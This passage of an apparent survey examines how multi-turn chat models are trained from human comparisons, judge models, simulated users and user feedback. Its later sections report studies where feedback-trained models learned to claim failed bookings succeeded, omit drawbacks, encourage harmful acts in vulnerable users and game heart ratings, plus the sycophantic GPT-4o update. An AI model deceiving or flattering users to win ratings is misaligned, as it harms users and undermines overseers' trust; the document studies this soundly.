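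The study with real people is more persuasive. Participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated the finished document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original Llama. Ratings of the original fell in the later exchanges, while ratings of the trained model rose. People using the trained model also finished 15.6% faster than those using the prompted model. One participant said the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over". The trained model had a milder version of this problem, and one participant complained of having to repeat information.

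Wu and colleagues argue that REFUEL and MTPO learn only correlations between replies and final results, whereas their method, *CollabLLM*, measures what a reply causes. This seems wrong for REFUEL, which also simulates how a conversation would continue after two different replies to the same history, so the difference in scores estimates a causal effect in the same sense. The two methods differ in that *CollabLLM* averages several short continuations of each reply and trains on the resulting ranking, while REFUEL simulates one continuation per reply, to the end of the conversation, and trains on the size of the score difference.

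Zhang and colleagues, who looked only one user reply ahead, also trained a version of Llama 2 to choose between asking a question and answering directly, with ties going to the direct answer. It asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while the version that always asked scored 32.8. Always asking looks better partly because the score doesn't count the user's time and the simulated users never leave.

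### What a pair costs

For a 10-turn dialogue, REFUEL first generates a conversation with ten replies. It then returns to turn $h$ and generates another $10-h+1$ replies, or 5.5 on average. A pair therefore takes an average of 15.5 replies and 13.5 simulated user messages. The table compares this with other ways of making a pair.

| Method | Model replies generated | Simulated user messages | Replies the loss trains |
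|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies to a stored history | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| REFUEL | 15.5 | 13.5 | 2 |
| Two separate conversations | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| *CollabLLM*, two candidate replies | at most 14 | at most 12 | 2 |
| The same, with every continuation played to the end | 29 | 27 | 2 |

A REFUEL pair therefore takes less compute than two separate conversations, but it trains a tenth as many replies. *CollabLLM*'s short window keeps its compute from growing with the length of the dialogue, but it misses any benefit that appears more than two exchanges later.

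Comparing replies at every turn of every branch would take far more computation. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for emotional support, rejects such comparisons because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue. If every branch splits into two replies at each of ten turns, the full tree has 2,046 replies. REFUEL avoids this by branching at one random turn. *MICA* doesn't branch. It credits each turn with the rewards that followed it in the actual conversation, combined with a comparison of immediate rewards across a group of conversations.

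All these continuations need a simulated user. Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained with a role-playing model as the user beat its untrained version in only 51% of comparisons judged by real people. Jiang and colleagues avoid simulation by training a Q-function on logged conversations and using it to score candidate replies. Each pair then requires just two replies, and any standard single-turn method can be used for training, but errors in the Q-function carry over directly to the policy.

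## Why are people's comparisons of long conversations hard to collect?

The papers that introduced the main multi-turn methods did not ask people to compare long dialogues. MTPO used Gemini's choices as labels, M-DPO used answer keys, DMPO used expert runs, and REFUEL used an existing reward model. Jiang and colleagues say that collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is often impractical, and instead learn from the outcomes of logged conversations.

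### Two conversations for one user

A trajectory-level preference compares two conversations about the same question, but people normally have only one. If they then ask a second model, they already know part of the answer.

A person could compare two conversations by holding both at once. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where a visitor chats with two anonymous models side by side and then votes for one. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people. But each message goes to both models, which becomes awkward once the conversations diverge. For example, if one model answers an ambiguous request and the other asks what the visitor meant, the visitor can't write a next message that suits both.

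The alternative is to have a different person hold each conversation. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed judges two finished chats, each between a model and a person, and asked them to compare only the models. The people's messages appeared in grey so that judges would pay less attention to them. But a model's replies depend on what its partner wrote, so a judge may have to weigh a full answer to an easy follow-up question against a partial answer to a harder one. Such differences average out over many pairs when the aim is to rank two models, but M-DPO's loss stays biased by the user's behaviour however many pairs there are.

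### The cost of reading

Suppose each dialogue has 3,000 words and a rater reads 240 words a minute. Reading both dialogues for one comparison then takes 25 minutes, and 20,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips, so they could have supplied 20,000 labels in about 22 hours.

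Short dialogues take much less time to rate. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken-dialogue models, 12 researchers each rated 60 dialogues in an average of 56.1 minutes, or less than a minute per dialogue. At that rate, 20,000 ratings would take about 310 hours. *F-Actor* nevertheless cites the time this takes as a reason to use automatic measures.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that it relied mostly on synthetic data for long-context training examples because it found human annotation largely impractical. The examples, mainly long documents and code, averaged about 38,000 tokens, or roughly two hours of reading. Meta also found that running DPO on short examples alone did not harm the model's performance on long ones, as long as the fine-tuned model already handled them well. So developers may not need long comparisons to keep a model good at reading long inputs,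 but Meta's result doesn't address whether they need them to teach a model to plan a long conversation.

Raters often have to do more than read. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, asked participants to select tags describing their mood after every turn, make several yes-or-no judgements, write an ideal reply and compare three candidate replies. Only 38 of its 200 conversations went beyond six turns, which *AttuneBench* attributes to this workload. Laborious labelling can therefore keep long conversations out of a dataset. To find out whether tired raters also judge less well, researchers would have to compare early and late ratings from the same session.

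### How often do people agree?

Raters often disagree even about single replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers preferred the same one of two replies about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Agreement on judgements of whole conversations ranges from about that level to much higher. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers sorted 300 real chatbot conversations into completed, partially completed and not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about conversations without a concrete task, such as when a user writes "Hi" and the model asks how it can help. The sample also contained more incomplete conversations than normal use would produce,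 and these may be harder to classify.

By contrast, *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) reports a kappa of 0.83 between two researchers who compared 400 pairs of whole dialogues and judged which system they would be more likely to talk to again. Both had experience with dialogue systems, and they could answer "cannot tell". Chatbots in 2020 also often failed in obvious ways, which probably made it easier for them to agree.

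Requiring more raters to agree lowers the agreement rate, even if each rater is just as consistent. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) introduces UPHELD, a dataset in which five people labelled each turn. All five agreed on about 25% of items, which is what we'd expect if each person independently gave the most common label 76% of the time.

The wording of the question may also affect how often judges agree. Li and colleagues tested 13 questions on hand-picked pairs in which one speaker was a person and the other a weak, repetitive model. When they asked judges which speaker was more boring to talk to, 69.6% gave the more common answer. When they told judges that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and asked which was more interesting, 86.7% did. All judges gave the same answer to one question about knowledge. Each question had only about 20 answers,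 so chance could explain part of these differences. The pairs were also deliberately easy to judge, and agreement on closer pairs would be lower.

These studies differ in their questions, raters and chatbots, so we can't tell from them how much agreement falls as conversations get longer.

### Choosing replies, comparing chats or giving scores

Li and colleagues wanted to replace Likert scores, in which a person chats with a model and then rates it on a scale such as 1 to 4. People use such scales differently, and the first system they see affects how they rate the next. The researchers therefore compared seven models and human speakers in all 28 pairings, asking judges which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. The results ranked the models and humans in a consistent order, without the circular preferences that a general preference model allows. This order comes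 from averages over many chats, so preferences between individual conversations could still be circular. The choices were also noisy, with judges preferring human speakers to the lowest-ranked model only 67% of the time.

Comparisons sometimes detected fewer differences than scores did. Earlier papers had published Likert scores for nine of the pairings. The scores showed a statistically significant difference in five of the nine, while comparisons of chats with people showed one in only three. When each model talked to itself instead, comparisons showed a significant difference in all nine. In a second set of dialogues, about topics from Wikipedia, comparisons found differences in eight of ten pairings and scores found them in six.

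*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods. In four of them, people chatted with a model, each side sending six messages, and crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn, compared two finished chats, rated each reply, or rated a finished chat. In the fifth, crowdworkers compared two chats that models had held with themselves (self-chats). The table shows how often BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, beat three variants of itself in people's preferences.

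| Variant | Choose a reply each turn | Compare finished chats | Compare self-chats | Rate each reply | Rate the finished chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Not fine-tuned on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. The model without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a chat notices this at once, while someone reading a transcript may not. Whole-chat methods did slightly better in the comparison with the smaller model, where differences were subtle. The per-turn columns make per-turn methods look somewhat better than they were, because the researchers left out the first turn or two and counted which model won more turns in each chat. When every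 choice counted equally, the figures in the first column were 63%, 48% and 80%.

A higher figure in the table doesn't necessarily mean a better method for collecting training data. In the first row, the two models differed only in the length of their replies, and seeing the replies side by side made the difference obvious. Many workers preferred the longer ones. If that preference has little to do with quality, a more sensitive method would only teach a model to write longer replies.

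The two kinds of feedback took similar amounts of time to collect. On average, 231 choices between replies took 5.73 hours, and 324 comparisons of finished chats took 6.03 hours. That is about 1.5 minutes per choice and 1.1 minutes per comparison, although the people choosing replies also had to write their side of the chat. Comparing whole chats is therefore practical when they are this short. The time per comparison grows with the length of the chat, whereas a person already in a conversation only has to read the two new replies.

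Smith and colleagues also had workers rate individual replies and the finished chat. Ratings of later replies predicted the final rating better than ratings of earlier replies did. The workers may have remembered the end best, which would be a recency bias, or the later replies may have mattered more. If it is a bias, people who label whole conversations will tend to undervalue a good question near the start.

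### One bit for dozens of replies

A choice between two conversations carries at most one bit of information, and disagreement between raters reduces this. Suppose that one conversation in each pair really is better and that raters make mistakes independently. If two raters agree 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's data, each is right about 75% of the time, and a label carries only about 0.2 bits. Two 20-turn conversations contain 40 replies, so the label provides an average of about 0.005 bits per reply.

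Suppose that a habit, such as summarising the user's request before answering, raises a conversation's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%. Distinguishing this effect from random variation takes about 1,500 pairs in which only one conversation shows the habit. At 25 minutes a pair, people would have to read for about 640 hours to detect the effect of one habit.

Raters can give more than one bit of information per comparison by saying how much better the winner was. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", which Meta used to make its reward model separate clear winners from losers by a wider margin. For Llama 3, Meta kept the scale but dropped the margin, whose benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Anthropic also collected the strength of each preference, but used it only to discard the weakest preferences.

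The strength of a preference could matter more for conversations, but the result depends on how raters use the scale. In the clarifying-question example, suppose the four levels count as 1 to 4 points. If raters call the question "significantly better" (4) when it wins by 7 points and the direct answer "slightly better" (2) when the question loses by 3, asking averages $0.4\times4-0.6\times2=+0.4$, which correctly favours the question. If they instead call the direct answer "better" (3), the average is −0.2, which favours the direct answer.

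### Why labels go stale

A judgement of a finished conversation remains valid after training, but the new policy no longer produces conversations like it. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model can quickly become less accurate on replies from a newer policy. Meta therefore collected labels in weekly batches and, before each round of training, gathered new ones on replies from its latest models. About once a week for five weeks, Anthropic updated the models its crowdworkers talked to.

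To compare 20,000 pairs of 3,000-word dialogues within a week, a company would need about 208 people reading for 40 hours each.

Relying only on recent data can also make a model worse at some tasks. Meta trained each Llama 2 chat model, up to the third version, on the best replies sampled from the version before. The third version was worse than earlier ones at some things, such as writing rhyming lines, so Meta began including the best replies from all earlier versions. For Llama 3, Meta used all its preference data to train the reward model but mainly the latest batches for DPO.

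### How large datasets avoid long comparisons

The large human preference datasets come mostly from live chats. Anthropic's crowdworkers asked a model for help and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies. The chat then continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness this way, and another 44,000 in chats where workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

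Meta's data have a similar form. For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in dialogues averaging 3.9 turns. For Llama 3, annotators compared replies at every turn of dialogues averaging 3.8 turns, and Meta split each dialogue into one example per turn. When Llama 3 used tools, a turn could contain several messages, so annotators compared individual messages instead. They could also edit a message if both candidates had major problems. An edit contains more information than a choice because it shows what the reply should have been. *AttuneBench* also has people compare replies at each turn.

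Workers have much less to read when they compare replies during a live chat, because they already know what came before. The average reply in Meta's Llama 2 data has 234 tokens, so reading two takes about a minute and a half. At 25 minutes each, 1.4 million comparisons would take about 590,000 hours. The workers are also the users, so they know better than an outside reader whether a clarifying question is welcome.

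But these labels are turn-level preferences, which workers give before seeing what either reply leads to. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, which a real user would discover only on trying them. Paid workers also have a reason to stay in the chat, so the 60% of users who leave after a question in the clarifying-question example would hardly appear in such data.

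The reply a worker chooses affects the rest of the conversation. In Anthropic's helpfulness chats, each choice moved the conversation in a better direction. In the chats meant to provoke harm, workers picked the more harmful reply, so the conversation got steadily worse. The researchers believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend letting workers choose the better reply in both kinds of chat.

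### Labelling what a user asked for

Some work on "preferences" in dialogue concerns a different task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues*, study how to record what a customer has asked for, such as a red item under $50. Annotators have to keep track of any changes to these wishes during the conversation. The researchers' IterChat format replaces the earlier turns with a list of the wishes so far, so annotators only have to update the list from the latest exchange.

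Four annotators labelled 288 dialogues in each format. The average time fell from 4.08 to 2.92 hours, and the share of labels that were exactly right rose from 73% to 84%. Accuracy can be measured here because there is a correct answer to what the customer asked for, but there is no correct answer to which of two conversations a person should prefer.

Summaries might still save time when people compare conversations. A list of wishes keeps everything that matters for Wang and colleagues' task, but a summary of a conversation could leave out the repetition, changes of tone and small contradictions that make one conversation worse than another, so its writer would partly decide which conversation people prefer.

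### Cheaper ways to involve people

Two conversations are quicker to compare if they share a beginning. If two 3,000-word dialogues are identical for the first 2,000 words, a rater reads 4,000 words instead of 6,000 and needs about 17 minutes instead of 25. The saving is at most half, even if the dialogues differ only in their last reply. The bigger benefit is that the rater compares two responses to the same situation. However, two different people still have to continue the conversation, one for each version. Shared beginnings also rule out comparisons between conversations that opened differently, which MTPO needs when preferences are circular.

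Raters could instead compare short segments. Two 500-word segments with a 150-word summary of what came before take about five minutes to read, and each label applies to fewer replies. But if a segment stops before the end of the conversation, the rater has to predict how the rest will go. Someone also has to choose the segments, and some of GPT-4o's choices for SDPO were debatable, so people would probably disagree about which segments to choose too.

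A single rating doesn't require a second conversation, and if users rate their own chats, nobody has to read a transcript. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions with AI agents, includes sessions that two people each rated for success, and uses their average score as the standard. Scores also record how good a conversation was. Suppose that in the clarifying-question example, a 1-to-5 scale corresponds to worths from 0 to 10. The direct answer gets 2.2 and asking averages $0.4\times5+0.6\times1=2.6$, so the better choice gets the higher average score.

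The main weakness of user ratings is that users who leave rarely give them. If only the users who answer the question rate the chat, asking it gets a score of 5 no matter how many users leave. To account for those who leave, developers would have to count an abandoned conversation as a low score, even though some users leave because they already have what they need. Smith and colleagues found that scores also depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available, so they had all four models rated at the same time.

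Developers can also choose which pairs people label. *Chatbot Arena* shows voters closely matched models more often because their order is the most uncertain. This is sensible for ranking models, since many votes can reveal a small difference, but less suitable for training. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the Llama 2 reward model matched the human choice 80.7% of the time when raters had called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Raters also agreed less with one another on similar replies, and near-ties became more common as the models improved. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better".

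Discarding near-ties saves reading time only if developers predict them before people read the conversations, for instance with a judge model. Developers would then tend to skip pairs that the judge wrongly rates as close, which are the pairs where human labels would be most useful. Labelling a random sample of the skipped pairs would show how often this happens.

The easiest change would be to add one question to the live chats that companies already run. Workers would choose a reply at each turn, as they do now, and rate the whole conversation at the end. When Smith and colleagues averaged workers' ratings of individual replies with their final ratings, they could detect differences between models slightly sooner than with the final ratings alone, and much sooner than with the reply ratings alone. If several workers brought the same task to the model, developers could turn their final ratings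 into preferences between whole conversations without anyone reading a transcript. These preferences would be noisy, because each rating would come from a different person. The chats would also have to run much longer than four turns for a model to learn anything about long conversations from them.

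## What is used in place of human comparisons, and what does it teach?

Most multi-turn experiments replace people with a judge model and a simulated user, because the judge can read two 3,000-word conversations in seconds and the simulated user can keep talking without fatigue. Companies with a deployed chatbot can also learn from how their users react. But a policy learns whatever raises its score, including how to exploit the mistakes of whatever replaces human comparisons.

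### Judge models and long conversations

*PRMB* (2026), a test based on counselling dialogues, points out that most tests of reward models use short exchanges. To fill the same gap in the training data, *MUSIC* (2025) supplements a standard preference dataset with about 31,000 pairs of conversations that differ over several turns.

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested judges on much longer material. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about how the conversation went. Four open models with up to 30 billion parameters had to pick the more successful conversation in each pair. The researchers also collected 200 voice calls, about five minutes each, in which a caller booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Human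 raters compared these calls.

In the table, the length rule always picks the longer of two conversations between strangers and the shorter of two flight calls. The judges' figures are for the best combination of model, prompt and input.

| Comparison | Length rule | Best judge | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, very successful or unsuccessful | 83.2% | 94.3% | – |
| Strangers, more ordinary pairs | 61.3% | 66.4% | – |
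| Flight calls, which agent did the task better | 65.0% | 64.7% | 84.2% |
| Flight calls, which agent sounded more human | 60.4% | 67.2% | 86.7% |

The ordinary pairs matter most for training, since two conversations by the same policy rarely differ as much as a great talk and an awkward one. On those pairs, the best judge was only 5 points better than a rule based only on length. When judging how well the agent did the task, it was no better than the rule and almost 20 points below people. The judges were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

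Two of the judges picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. If each pair appears in both orders, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, because it picks the second conversation in at most a fifth of the cases where the second is better. Scoring each conversation separately avoids the problem. One of the two judges, Qwen2.5-Omni, correctly distinguished very successful conversations from unsuccessful ones in 94.3% of pairs when it scored transcripts one at a time, but in only 55.0% when it saw both together. Newer models can have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset after a swap in order, though that test used long written outputs, not dialogues.

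Swapping the order does not correct a preference for length. On the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), judge models had a length bias of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. Strangers who got on well talked for longer, while raters tended to prefer the shorter flight call, so no fixed preference for length suits both. If the judge favors longer conversations, a policy can raise its score by dragging them out.

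A turn's position in a conversation can also affect its score. In a small pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), both the judge and five annotators gave later turns higher scores, but the judge's scores rose more. The annotators could see the judge's scores while they worked, which may have drawn their ratings closer to the judge's, so the real difference could be larger.

Models used as judges also favour their own conversations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical conversations of two to eight turns. In all 32 combinations of model and length, the model ranked its own conversation higher than outside judges did, and the gap showed no clear trend as conversations got longer. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments like Education Dialogue, which relied on Gemini at every stage.

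Judge models do best on narrow, concrete questions. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared six judges with 12 annotators on 37 conversations. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.68, and the annotators agreed with one another at 0.65. On the tool-using dialogues of *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.68 on whether the agent had completed the task, but only 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue. The two measures ranked the agents quite differently, so a policy that learns to produce well-rated dialogue won't necessarily complete more tasks.

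A judge's agreement with human annotators also depends on the rating scale. In the UPHELD data from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, on items where all five annotators agreed, a judge matched them 93% of the time with a two-way label and 63% of the time with a Likert scale.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

The usual simulator is a language model prompted with a description of a user and a goal. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who acted out the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

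The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than people. They gave their details all at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without objecting, whereas people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones. Simulators also rated the agent too highly afterwards. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. The people in this study were also playing a part, so real customers may differ from simulators even more.

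*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with simulated and human users had similar numbers of turns and similar message lengths, but differed in what the users wrote. Polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39% of the simulated users' messages, compared with 20% of people's, and 19% contained a question, compared with 10%. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found simulated users too polite and wordy, though giving them a profile of a particular user improved them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing, found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour, and tried to narrow it by combining simulators that covered different kinds of behaviour.

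If simulated users cooperate more than real ones, a model can learn the opposite of what it should. In the clarifying-question example, asking isn't worthwhile if only 20% of users reply. If 20% of real users reply but 40% of simulated ones do, the model learns to ask when it should answer.

Suh and colleagues measured how a user simulator's realism affects the assistant trained with it. Their simplest simulator played a user with a given goal. Others began with a real user's opening message or played a persona, such as an impatient person. They made the most realistic one by fine-tuning a model on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. They then had 283 people write a text with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and choose the better reply each time.

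People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of these choices, and to the assistant trained with the simplest role-player in 57.3%. Judge models scored the role-player's assistant 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that role-player, up from 68.5 before training, but people saw no real difference between it and the untrained assistant. Tests with the training simulator can therefore show a large improvement that people don't notice. Participants chose between replies at each turn, so we don't know which complete conversations they would have preferred.

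A bigger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. On WildBench, enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68.4% to 75.0%. Enlarging the simulators that only role-played users brought no significant gain.

Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't always make a simulator realistic, though. UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat users, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the prompted models. The model is small, and WildChat's users were chatting with a general assistant, not trying to return a purchase. A simulator probably needs data from the kind of conversation it will be used for.

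### DIAL

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, had data of this kind from consenting users of the mental-health chatbot Ash. Their method trains a simulator to pass as a real user:

1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model learns to imitate the users' side of up to 160,000 real sessions.
2. The simulator holds new sessions with chatbots. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell these sessions from real ones. After each user message $t$, it gives a probability $p_t$ that the session is real.
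3. Each message gets a score for how much it changed the discriminator's mind.
4. The method takes the two messages with the lowest scores, has the simulator write eight alternatives to each, and pairs good alternatives with bad ones.
5. DPO trains the simulator on these pairs. The next round starts with a new discriminator.

The score is the change in log-odds:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

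A message that lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 scores about −1.39. The method keeps a pair only if the preferred message scores above zero and the rejected one below zero. Zhu and colleagues chose DPO in fixed rounds because a simulator that kept training against one discriminator would learn to exploit its quirks.

After three rounds, the simulated sessions were much harder to tell from real ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the discriminator's score at turn 10 fell from 0.80 to 0.34. Members of the research team, shown a real and a simulated session side by side, picked the real one 67% of the time before these rounds and 55% afterwards. With 100 pairs per simulator, 55% is consistent with guessing. The discriminator still did better later in a session than at the first turn, where it scored about 0.06, so small oddities seem to add up over a conversation.

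A simulator is useful for testing if it reveals the same problems that users run into. Zhu and colleagues measured how often 14 chatbots made mistakes with real users and with simulated ones. The correlation between the two was 0.53 for the simulator before the DPO rounds, 0.82 after two rounds and 0.78 after three. A prompted Llama model of the same size, with no fine-tuning, reached 0.63. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 is wide, from about 0.51 to 0.94.

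Zhu and colleagues did not train a chatbot against the simulator. Suh and colleagues report results suggesting that this would help, but they warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. A simulator fine-tuned on old conversations has to extrapolate from people's reactions to existing chatbots to predict how they would react to a new one.

### Signals that real users leave

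Users of a deployed chatbot react to it without being asked. *UXBench Pro* (2026) builds reward models from three kinds of reaction: likes and dislikes, choices between two answers, and requests to regenerate an answer. For regeneration requests, it assumes that the later version is better. All three reactions concern a single reply.

The next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use it as a training signal without a reward model or preference labels. Suppose the model gives the reply $y$ after the history $x$, and the user responds with $o$. The same model then reads the history again with $o$ added as a hint, and recalculates the probability of each token $y_i$ that it wrote:

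$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds a needless explanation, and the user complains. When the complaint is added to its input, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its $A_i$ is about −1.6.

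Four models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got worse at hard maths and coding prompts. The gains for two Olmo models were small. The training signal came from real users, but the tests were automatic and mostly measured single replies.

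This method could also discourage clarifying questions. Once the model can see the user's explanation, the question is unnecessary and its tokens become less likely. Training would therefore make the model ask less often, even though the question prompted the explanation. Users who leave without replying provide no signal.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found with similar logs that using the content of users' feedback, not just whether it was positive or negative, helped on short questions but not on the longer ones in WildBench.

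In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used as a training signal the heart that people can add to a reply in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the trained models on the public, with at least a million prompts per version. Giving the heart score a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. If the usual rate in the test was also 0.1%, the larger gain amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 replies.

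A heart is weak evidence of whether a whole conversation succeeded. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to whether new users came back. A 10-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return. Training on return visits would be closer to a judgement of the whole experience, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a reply. The developers of Ash had the same difficulty.

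### Learning to please the user

A model rewarded by user feedback can raise its reward by giving better help or by influencing how users rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the second possibility, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users who rated its messages. The researchers then used KTO, the method that needs no pairs, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

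The researchers chose situations where ratings could mislead. In one, the tool for making a user's booking failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were considering something harmful, such as gambling, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users wanted a chatbot therapist to approve of their drinking, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

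Not everyone would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave the other 98% suitable advice. Training on extreme ratings can give a small group a large influence. If developers use the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples, a 2% group whose members all give top ratings supplies 32% of those examples.

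The attempted fixes worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy task, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem.

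This is weaker evidence about long conversations than it may seem, because the model gave only one or two replies per conversation during training. In trials with up to ten replies, training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test the model with real users, which would be costly and raise ethical problems.

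Evidence from real people shows milder versions of the same effect. In Han and colleagues' experiments, too much weight on hearts produced a model that kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. Helpfulness scores also fell as the weight increased. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions.

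### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

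OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the users' response. When a developer uses users' ratings both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, the release check can miss the problems that those ratings caused in training.

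It is less clear how much this applies to multi-turn training. OpenAI describes rewarding single responses to a prompt, not whole conversations, and the update included several changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This supports considering longer-term effects, but rewarding complete conversations would not by itself have prevented the problem, because a user who enjoys flattery may also give a good rating at the end of a long conversation.

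### Rating after the consequences

In RLHS, the delayed-rating method of Liang and colleagues, a language model simulates the outcome before the rating is given. A false claim about a television can raise the customer's expectations, and therefore any rating given on the spot, but it can't change which television arrives. Because the simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by lying about the product, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

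The training labels came from simulated customers, but Liang and colleagues also tested the resulting assistants on 200 people. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement. They asked the assistant about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. They then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

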